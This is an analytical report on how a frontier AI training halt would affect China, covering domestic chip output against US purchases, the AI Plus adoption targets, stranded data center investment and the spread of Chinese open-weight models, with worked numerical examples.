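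Reports differ on the size of the next version. The Taiwanese news site SETN reported that Huawei had cut it from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which an expert attributed to shortages of production capacity and memory. Two days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still gave the larger number.

Large clusters of weak chips use a lot of electricity, but China has plenty. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and will have that of 141,000 in early 2028. Its chips and other computing equipment would then need about twice as much power as now.

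### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government has been steering companies away from Nvidia, most recently by withholding approval for large-scale imports of the H200. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) cites estimates by the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025 and was heading for 8 per cent in 2026. Beijing has also added domestic AI chips to an official procurement list and drafted a plan for a national network of data centers in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese.

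Chinese chipmakers can gain market share while the total supply of AI chips in China falls. The market research firm TrendForce counted about 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, of which roughly 1.6 million were Chinese. It expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026 and domestic suppliers to take 90 per cent of the market. If that growth rate applied to all 1.6 million, Chinese suppliers would ship about 3 million chips, and the total market would be about 3.3 million. Self-reliance would then leave Chinese companies with about a sixth fewer chips than in 2025, and the loss in computing power would be larger because Nvidia's chips are generally better.

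Beijing may be willing to accept having fewer chips in order to build up its own chip industry. A halt would make this easier to accept, since Chinese developers would lose less by having fewer chips while frontier AI wasn't advancing.

### Estimates of Chinese output

Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips.

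| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Not given |
| Huawei chips, optimistic case from the Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Cambricon chips, JP Morgan | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 | 450,000–480,000 |
| Huawei's compute, Epoch AI | Not given | 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's | About 1% of Nvidia's with Chinese HBM alone |
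| Huawei's compute, analysis cited by Anthropic | Not given | 4% of Nvidia's | 2% of Nvidia's |
| Chinese compute as a share of US production, Institute for Progress | 1–4% | 1–2% | Not given |

The Council's figures come from a TrendForce summary, and JP Morgan's come from Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, well above JP Morgan's estimate. The two sources also differ on 2025, when TrendForce counted 116,000 Cambricon chips. JP Morgan counted only large chips made at SMIC, which may explain part of the difference.

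The estimates for computing power in 2026 range from about 1 to 4 per cent, largely because they make different assumptions about foreign memory. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's compute that year. The Institute for Progress also compares Chinese output with all US production, including chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Peak calculation speed would be a less useful measure during a training halt, because running a model often depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. If Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

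### How the ratio would change over two and five years

If a halt began in January 2027, the United States would start it with about seven times as many AI chips as China, measured in H100-equivalents. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, so the total was about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled that year, so companies added about 13 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that sales of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would add 33 million in 2026 and have 53 million at the end of it. The same page puts the American share of chips since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. Those shares of 53 million are about 38 million and 5.3 million.

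Chinese additions in this example are Huawei's output with Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. For 2027 the example uses 0.35 million, which fits the trend. After 2028 there are two paths. On the slow path, output doubles every year. The fast path follows Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which a huge expansion of Chinese memory production lets Huawei make 12 to 18 million in 2030. For this path the example uses about 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in each of the next two years.

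American additions are 72 per cent of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to rise from 23 million in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. In the example, Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028.

| American purchases during the halt | US-to-China ratio after 2 years | After 5 years, slow Chinese path | After 5 years, fast Chinese path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as forecast | 22 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
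| Fall to half the forecast | 14 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Only replace old chips | 6 to 1 | 2 to 1 | About equal |

If American companies kept buying as forecast, China would be further behind in compute at the end of a two-year or five-year halt than at the start. Over two years, its position would improve only if American companies added fewer than about 5 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly a fifth of what they are adding in 2026. Over five years, it could improve if American purchases fell by just half, but only on the fast path, which depends on memory factories that China hasn't built yet.

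The example leaves out China's chip imports, chips from Huawei's competitors and chips with slower memory, as well as every American chip that Nvidia did not design. Even if counting the omitted Chinese chips tripled China's additions over the first two years, the ratio would rise in the first two cases.

How far American purchases would fall is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Stopping most of the research would free close to half of OpenAI's chips to serve customers, and the company might need few new ones for a while. But stopping only large training runs would free much less, and companies other than the leading labs use much of the world's compute. It is easier to imagine purchases halving than falling to the level needed just to replace old chips.

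### If Chinese chipmakers lose orders too

A halt would also reduce demand for chips in China. Labs that stopped training would have spare chips and less reason to order models such as the 960DT. If Huawei's output also fell to half its fast-path level while American purchases halved, the American advantage after five years would be about 9 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, slightly worse for China than at the start. SMIC and CXMT would lose production experience as well as revenue, so their yields would improve more slowly.

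A halt on training seems unlikely to reduce China's output of AI chips much in the first year or two. Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, so a moderate fall in orders would mainly shorten the queue. Many of these orders are also for inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, Huawei based its forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion, on existing orders for the 950PR. If the halt applied only above a ceiling that Chinese labs had not yet reached, they would also keep training for a while.

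Foreign competition could be a bigger problem later. If American companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere and would probably press Washington to let it sell them to China. Beijing would then have to choose between getting more compute quickly and protecting Huawei's orders. It has lately chosen Huawei, but it would give up more by doing so if Nvidia's chips were cheaper and better.

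Some proposals would also limit chips, which could remove China's possible gain altogether. If an agreement froze both countries' stocks, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would stay at about 7 to 1. China would be giving up near-parity if the halt lasted five years and, without the freeze, American purchases would have collapsed and Chinese memory production soared. But China would be much better off with a freeze during a two-year halt if American companies would otherwise keep buying chips, raising the ratio to about 22 to 1.

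## Using existing models: the AI Plus programme

China could still carry out most of its official AI policy during a training halt, because that policy is mainly about getting companies, households and public offices to use AI. China would therefore lose fairly little in the first years. It would lose more the longer the halt lasted, because the largest gains Chinese developers hope for depend on models that nobody has built yet.

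The case that a pause would cost China little starts from the view that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued this in The Wire China in 2025. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, its leaders have not made it a national target, and there is no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Beijing wants economic growth from adopting AI, which a pause would still allow.

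The argument that a pause would do China little harm depends on four assumptions: current models are good enough to meet the adoption targets, most of the benefit comes from using them more widely, China is held back more by a shortage of chips to run models than by a lack of better models, and Beijing really does prioritise using AI over advancing the frontier.

### The targets and how Beijing pursues them

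China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* in August 2025. The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It aims for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The State Council did not say what these are percentages of. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables, so a household could count towards the target by replacing an old phone. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy, much more than the State Council promised.

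To reach the targets, the government offers funding and public procurement, shared datasets and computing, technical standards, training, and more tolerance for trials that fail. It is also setting up "pilot bases", where companies can test AI for a particular industry before buying it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates these measures, and local governments add their own targets. Chongqing aims for 70 per cent in 2026, a year before the national deadline (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, 2025).

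Manufacturing has a separate policy, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated. The government will select 1,000 exemplary companies and wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models.

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a separate box on AI Plus that repeats the six fields and adds specific uses, such as managing power grids, assisting diagnosis in local clinics and putting robots in dangerous jobs. The plan is more cautious about large language models in government offices, where it calls for "safe, prudent, and orderly" deployment.

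### What officials have counted in 2026

The main official figures measure different things.

| Official figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | NDRC, reported in December | "Overall penetration" of AI in key industries, with no published definition |
| Over 30% | Industry ministry, first half of 2026 | Larger manufacturers that have adopted AI |
| Over 56,000 basic and 9,000 advanced | Industry ministry, first half of 2026 | Smart factories built so far |
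| More than 30 | Reported in December | National AI pilot bases |

The 80 per cent figure comes from Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) and the 30 per cent figure from Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Both could be correct if an industry counts as penetrated once some of its companies use AI. The lower figure is more useful here because it is a share of companies. It means up to 70 per cent of larger manufacturers had not adopted AI by mid-2026, which leaves much room to spread existing models.

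Neither figure measures how much AI is used or what it achieves. The evidence on results is mostly individual cases, which state media probably chose because they went well. JAKA Robotics says its robot cut the time to handle a bin of parts at a headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28. A data scientist at the video site Bilibili said in *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) that his team uses AI agents in customer service, advertising and diagnostic analysis.

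The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, reported in September that efficiency had risen by 20 to 30 per cent at some Chinese manufacturers that adopted AI, according to Xinhua's Korean-language report *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026). This is better evidence than a company's own account, but it covers only some adopters, so the figure can't be extended to manufacturing as a whole, let alone to services or government.

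### Whether current models can meet the targets

China could almost certainly meet the 2027 and 2030 targets with the models of late 2026. The targets are for numbers of devices and agents, with no minimum level of ability. The general-purpose models that manufacturers are supposed to use already exist. Companies could also keep adapting models to particular industries during a halt, as long as the adapted models stayed below the ceiling.

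In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, said the main obstacles to large-scale adoption in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production lines, and cost, rather than limitations of the models. But some of these obstacles depend partly on the model, since a better one might make fewer mistakes and need less adjustment for each production line. Much of the work of adoption would still remain however good the model was.

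Before a metal-parts factory in Qingdao could use an AI programming system, a team of 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings. The system now saves the factory more than 3 million yuan (about $450,000) a year and about a week of development time on each new order. If each member of the team cost 100,000 yuan a year, the preparation would have cost 8 million yuan, or more than two and a half years of savings. A training halt would not interrupt this kind of preparation, and the results would still be useful when better models arrived.

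### Which gains would survive a halt

Power-line inspection is a good test because a Chinese utility already uses AI for it. The steep slopes of Mount Tai make patrols on foot slow and dangerous. The local branch of State Grid flies drones along the lines and uses AI to check the photographs for 12 types of defect. An employee told Xinhua that the system had found 31 potential hazards in the Mount Tai scenic area this year and made patrols seven times as efficient.

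| Possible gain | What a training halt would do to it |
|---|---|
| Using the same system on more lines | Nothing, if there are enough drones and chips |
| Recognising a 13th type of defect | Very little, because a small specialised model would be far below the ceiling |
| Checking each photograph more cheaply | Little, as long as research on efficiency continues |
| Judging an unfamiliar fault and planning the repair | Limit it to what models at the ceiling can do |
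| Learning from each repair, as an employee would | Probably postpone it until training resumes |

Chinese developers see the largest gains in the last row. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed it with potential investors in May 2026, according to a transcript that leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that an institution involved in the investment verified it for a Chinese newspaper.

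In the fuller Chinese account, ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光*, Liang Wenfeng says current AI cannot really replace employees because people have to supply the relevant context again for every new task. He expects the next generation of models to solve this through continual learning, or picking up knowledge on the job. If he is right, a halt would preserve most of AI's current use as a tool but delay most of the work it might do in place of employees. Continual learning would also complicate inspections, because a model that keeps learning in use is in a sense still training.

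Software agents would lose more from a pause than inspection systems, because their value depends on completing long and varied tasks without help. If the pause capped capabilities at the level of the best American models, Chinese companies could still try to catch up. Kimi K3 was well behind those models in July's simulated cyberattack.

Slow adoption also makes a halt look cheaper than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation of models would eventually raise China's output by 3 per cent, that companies would adopt it at an even pace over five years, and that a two-year halt begins just before it arrives. During the halt, China loses only 1.2 per cent of one year's output, because few companies would have adopted the new models by then. But every later stage of adoption also comes two years late, so the total loss reaches 6 per cent of a year's output, four-fifths of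 it after the halt has ended. The loss would be smaller if companies used the two years to prepare their data and then adopted the models faster.

### Chips or better models

Chinese companies disagree about whether they are short of chips for inference. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports what both companies told analysts in the week the American rule on remote access took effect. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, expected the rule not to affect its cloud business, which mainly runs inference and needs a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would now take longer to train. Tencent therefore seems to be shorter of chips for training than for inference.

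In the same week, a deputy general manager of Tencent's financial cloud business said that demand for compute was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Tencent sells cloud services, so its manager had a reason to stress scarcity, just as Mitchell had a reason to reassure investors. Alibaba's chief executive was less relaxed than Mitchell, saying that the rule would affect next year's products and services and suggesting that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent. The company's AI and cloud revenue had grown by 53 per cent over the previous year.

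Part of the problem is that chips are in the wrong places. Amanda Liang reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) that the use of models and agents was causing shortages of advanced compute while weaker capacity sat idle, partly because of incompatible software. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites cloud utilisation rates of about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. She reads the plan as an attempt to get more out of the hardware China already has.

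Prices are also mixed evidence of a compute shortage. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) describes AI companies in July having to choose between raising prices to ration scarce compute and lowering them to win customers. By November, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek were offering discounts of up to 50 per cent on some products, which companies with no spare capacity would be unlikely to do.

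China is probably short of good chips for both training and inference, and there is little evidence that the inference shortage is worse. A pause would still ease the inference shortage by freeing chips now used for training.

### Whether Beijing puts use ahead of the frontier

Official documents give more space and more precise goals to using AI than to building more capable models, but they support both. The State Council set numerical targets for adoption but none for model capability. In the same document, it promised support for new model designs, better training methods, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

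The five-year plan is similarly mixed. It includes studies of whether to build such clusters and a commitment to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Under brain science, it also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". In the DigiChina collection, the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term for general AI means a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind, and that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention it. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but has not made the country's future depend on it.

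Other readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead. The plan's chapter on core technologies applies a similar phrase to a list that includes chips and basic software but not AI models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another DigiChina contributor, finds the plan strikingly similar to the American one because both aim to speed up AI's development as well as its spread.

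The claim that China isn't racing is therefore more accurate about the government's spending priorities than about its long-term aims. A halt of a year or two would disrupt little in the plan, but one lasting beyond 2030 would require Beijing to give up something it has told its researchers to pursue.

### Companies that aim at general AI

DeepSeek is much more firmly committed to AGI than the government is. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told investors about this commitment before the company's first funding round, which valued it at roughly $52 billion. According to the transcript, AGI is DeepSeek's only main line of work, and the company has given up video generation and other popular products to improve its chances of achieving AGI. Liang expects continual learning to come first, then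 AI that improves itself, and then AI that helps people build more advanced AI. The last two steps are close to the recursive self-improvement that American pacing proposals are meant to slow, so even pacing could interfere with his plans if it applied to Chinese companies.

His priorities also differ from those of AI Plus. The government wants models made for particular industries, but he ranks agents for finance or medicine below general ones, according to *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. He told the investors that computing power was the company's biggest constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), and that DeepSeek trains models of their current size only because it lacks the compute for larger ones.

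A halt would therefore hurt DeepSeek far more than it would hurt a factory that uses its models. DeepSeek could train up to the ceiling, make its models cheaper and sell access to them, but Liang Wenfeng told the investors he did not find selling access especially attractive.

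## What a training halt would do to Chinese data center investment

A data center becomes a stranded asset if its expected earnings disappear before they have paid back its cost. A training halt would strand a Chinese data center only if the center depended on training and could not earn enough by running existing models instead. The big internet companies, which are doing most of the spending in 2026, could probably switch to running existing models. The centers that would struggle are mostly those that local governments promoted in places with few customers, and many of those already lose money.

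### Capital spending in 2026

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, spends the most. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its budget for the year by at least a quarter and set aside a larger share for Chinese chips. By August it was considering spending $70 billion, more than twice its 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027. Those figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (鞭牛士, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report.

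Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Its total for the first nine months was 166 billion, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan between April and September, nearly a third of the 380 billion it had planned to spend over three years, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

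The three state-owned telecom operators are moving money from phone networks into computing. Securities Daily's *三大运营商谋篇“词元经济”* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year China Mobile put 15.6 billion yuan into its computing network and China Unicom about 8.9 billion. China Telecom nearly doubled its computing investment, raising computing's share of its 32.4 billion yuan budget by 24.6 percentage points, which implies a share of about half. Citi (2026) expects AI to take about 60 per cent of the operators' capital spending in 2027, up from 37 per cent in 2026, and estimates that China Mobile plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027.

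| Spender | Figures for 2026 so far | Rough total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $70 billion under consideration | $70 billion |
| Tencent | 166 billion yuan in nine months | $37 billion |
| Alibaba | 118 billion yuan in six months | $35 billion |
| Three telecom operators, computing only | About 40 billion yuan in six months | $12 billion |

The last column totals about $154 billion, assuming that Tencent spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, that Alibaba and the operators keep spending at the same pace all year, and that a dollar buys 6.7 yuan. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much. Both totals leave out many other spenders and include some spending unrelated to AI. ByteDance and Alibaba also build abroad, so part of the Chinese money goes to data centers outside China.

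The spending has already strained company finances. Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, and Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* reports that Tencent's free cash flow also turned negative. Tencent expects its capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

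Wu also said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets because rules on access to computing are changing around the world. If it does, a halt would disrupt less investment. If a halt came at the start of 2027, companies could still cancel much of their planned investment. By the middle of 2028, they would own the equipment and would have had little time to earn back its cost.

### Local computing centers and how much customers use them

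Under a national scheme called "East Data, West Computing", China builds data centers in western regions, where electricity and land are cheap, to serve customers in the east. Local governments have added many centers of their own. 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, counts more than 500 AI computing centers in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

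According to the same article, so many were built without customers because local governments judge projects by the money invested, the number of server racks and the rated computing power. Potential customers care instead about the price of an hour on a chip and the cost of running a model. Construction subsidies also attracted investors who knew little about the business.

Reports from early 2025 of new data centers standing empty are now out of date. China's daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). But a lot of capacity still goes unused. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that customers used 1.4 billion of the about 3.8 billion chip-hours that Chinese AI centers offered in 2025,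 or 36.8 per cent. Chinese newspapers still quoted that percentage as current in November 2026.

A second common utilisation figure, 30 per cent, measures how much of the chips' rated computing capacity is used. Zhang Jin of Tencent's cloud business calculated it from two estimates: chips carry about half the load they could, and they work at about 60 per cent of their rated efficiency. On his figures, about 50 per cent of capacity is idle and another 20 per cent is lost to inefficiency, though commentators often conclude that the whole 70 per cent is idle. 虎嗅网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five things that people in the industry call utilisation, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of computing that earns money. It also criticises the widely repeated estimate that 80 per cent of Chinese data centers are idle, because it mixes AI centers with ordinary ones.

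Utilization varies widely around the average. Wu says that almost no chips in Alibaba's cloud are idle, and the best-run platforms sell 90 to 95 per cent of their capacity. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, finds most of the idle capacity at small operators and local state-owned platforms. Centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. Western China has about 33 per cent of the country's AI compute but only 11 per cent of the demand, according to market estimates cited by 郭. The national planning agency has begun to restrict approvals for new large centers.

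### What can move from training to inference

Tencent's president told investors in November that the company's new infrastructure can both train models and generate tokens for users (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Tencent has a greater shortage of chips for training than for inference, so a halt would mainly stop work for which it already struggles to find enough chips.

郭 puts training at 25 per cent of China's AI compute. If all of that moved to inference, inference capacity would grow by a third. 郭 also says demand for compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, customers would use up the extra capacity in about two and a half months. If demand only doubled each year, they would use it up in about five months. The actual increase in capacity would be smaller, because a halt would still allow training below the ceiling.

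Even if owners switched their data centers from training models to running finished ones, some of what they paid for would lose its value. Training one large model on thousands of chips requires fast links throughout the cluster, because the chips constantly exchange results. A copy of a finished model usually runs on a much smaller group of chips, so much of the money spent on linking those groups together would earn nothing after the switch. Chips from lesser-known makers may also sit idle, because customers must adapt their models to each brand and many won't do so without good software and support. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) describes one project that stayed mostly unused until the chipmaker's engineers came to tune it, after which utilisation rose above 80 per cent.

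Distance is probably a weaker obstacle than Chinese commentators suggest. 郭 notes that data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the most demanding uses need a response within 5. That delay is too long for helping to steer a car, but it hardly matters for an agent that works on a task for an hour. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity and good access to Beijing, has attracted large technology companies. Its operating and planned data centers now total about 12.5 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025.

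How soon a training halt cost a data center's owner money would depend on the lease. ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data center capacity and leases most of it from other companies, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), citing SemiAnalysis. A landlord with a long lease would normally collect the same rent whether ByteDance used the building to train models or to run them. The landlord could lose that rent when the lease ended, or earlier if the contract let a tenant leave once the law forbade the planned use.

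### An example with two clusters

Suppose two clusters each cost 10 billion yuan and last five years. The first, which is busy and close to its customers, earns 3 billion yuan a year after running costs, half of it from training, so it pays for itself in three years and four months. Wu says Alibaba can recover its investment in AI computing within three years. The second, a remote center designed for training, earns 1.5 billion yuan a year, 80 per cent of it from training, and would need almost seven years to pay for itself. 郭 puts the payback period for clusters of 10,000 chips or more at six to eight years.

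In this example, a halt begins at the end of the second year and lasts for the rest of both clusters' lives. Converting either cluster to inference costs 200 million yuan. Inference then replaces 80 per cent of the lost training earnings at the busy cluster and 30 per cent at the remote one. All the numbers except the payback periods are invented, and the example leaves out interest.

| Billion yuan over five years | Busy cluster | Remote training center |
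|---|---|---|
| Earnings without a halt | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Earnings with a halt, no conversion | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Earnings with a halt and conversion | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Loss from the halt, no conversion | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Loss from the halt with conversion | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The busy cluster recovers its cost in every case, so the halt reduces its owner's profit without stranding the asset. Even without a halt, the remote center would have fallen 2.5 billion yuan short of recovering its cost. The halt roughly doubles that shortfall, even after conversion.

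A halt would hurt a newer cluster more. If the halt began on the day the busy cluster opened and the owner could not convert it, the cluster would earn only 7.5 billion yuan, 2.5 billion less than it cost. With conversion, it would still earn 13.3 billion.

The service life is the least certain assumption. According to one of the 虎嗅网 articles, AI equipment may lose its value within two years because new chips arrive so often. In that case both clusters would be worthless before the halt began, and the halt would cost their owners nothing. But 郭 reports that the market still values some high-end chips at 70 per cent of their original price after five years. American export controls partly explain such prices, and as long as the controls kept good chips scarce, the owner of a surplus cluster could probably sell or rent out its chips.

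### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders in Alibaba and Tencent would be among the first to lose, but the two companies also have the most customers for inference. These shareholders have already accepted large sacrifices for AI. Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) describes the results Alibaba published in August. A halt would give both companies a reason to spend less, which would improve their cash flow but reduce their hopes of growth.

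ByteDance sought a $20 billion bank loan and raised $29.6 billion (Dina 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, so foreign banks share the risk. ByteDance can repay it from its advertising and other businesses, so a halt alone would be unlikely to cause a default.

Independent data center companies have less to fall back on. Sinnet, a listed operator, lost 759 million yuan in 2025 after adding a record 26,000 racks, with only about 60 per cent of its racks occupied. Chipmakers would lose some future orders, but they would not lose money on chips they had already sold.

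Local governments would bear losses through the computing companies they own, and state banks through their loans to those companies. 郭 puts telecom companies at 28 per cent of the market, cloud companies at 25 and independent providers at 22, which leaves about a quarter for local state-owned platforms.

### A smaller loss in a more awkward place

China's smaller outlay should make its total loss much smaller than America's. The burden would also be lighter relative to the size of its economy, which is about two-thirds as large as America's at market exchange rates. American data centers also have more income to lose, because they are nearly full. 郭 cites a vacancy rate of about 1 per cent in North America, where customers have already reserved 95 per cent of the capacity under construction.

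Most of the losses at idle data centers would occur with or without a halt, because a center without tenants has no training income to lose. Some argue that even a small added loss would be hard for China to deal with, because much of it would fall on local governments that are already deep in debt and may need the central government's help to cover it. Local officials have also staked their records on the projects. But Beijing will have to decide who pays for the idle centers' losses even without a halt.

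A halt could still hurt these centers indirectly. Cloud companies with spare chips would compete for the inference customers that half-empty local centers need. In the example, the remote center might then replace none of its lost training earnings, rather than 30 per cent. Fast growth in demand would limit the harm, but probably not for centers whose chips customers already avoid.

The local problem therefore makes a halt somewhat harder for Beijing to accept, but it seems a weak reason to refuse one. The central government could help by paying for the use of idle centers. Economic Daily already recommends giving computing vouchers to users instead of subsidizing builders. Pacing would require much less of this support, because under a waiting period companies could keep training models and would need their clusters almost as much as before.

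## Open-weight models as an economic and diplomatic stake

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which has become one of China's main ways of gaining influence abroad. A pause would threaten that influence mainly if the agreement also restricted publication. If it stopped frontier development but let labs keep publishing, free Chinese models would probably become more competitive with paid American ones.

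### Why Chinese labs give their models away

A company that sells access to a model abroad needs chips to run it, and Chinese companies are short of them. If a company publishes the weights instead, users pay for inference themselves. A bank in Brazil or a cloud company in Texas can download the model and run it on its own Nvidia chips, so a lab with little compute can still reach users worldwide.

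Open-weight models also suit customers who would not send their data to a server in China, because the data never has to leave their machines. These customers may still distrust the model itself. Taiwan is building its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and training data, as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

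Publishing a model's weights also pushes prices down, since many companies can host the same model and compete for customers. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have kept competing aggressively on price even as their models have grown. The American bank JPMorgan, quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), judged that this summer's open Chinese models were much cheaper to run than American ones. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese models appeal especially to users in developing countries.

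The labs get some free development work in return. Outsiders adapt published models to new languages and tasks, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and report faults. The labs can then use these findings in their next releases.

### Downloads, derived models and use in research

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open language models, including American and European ones, up to March 2026, six times the total of a year earlier. The share of new derived models (versions that others make by retraining or adapting a published model) based on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months.

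*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a lower figure. It puts the Chinese share of new entries on Hugging Face at 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and between 43 and 51 per cent in the quarters since, about level with Western models. It counts datasets and re-uploaded copies as well as adapted models, which may explain much of the difference.
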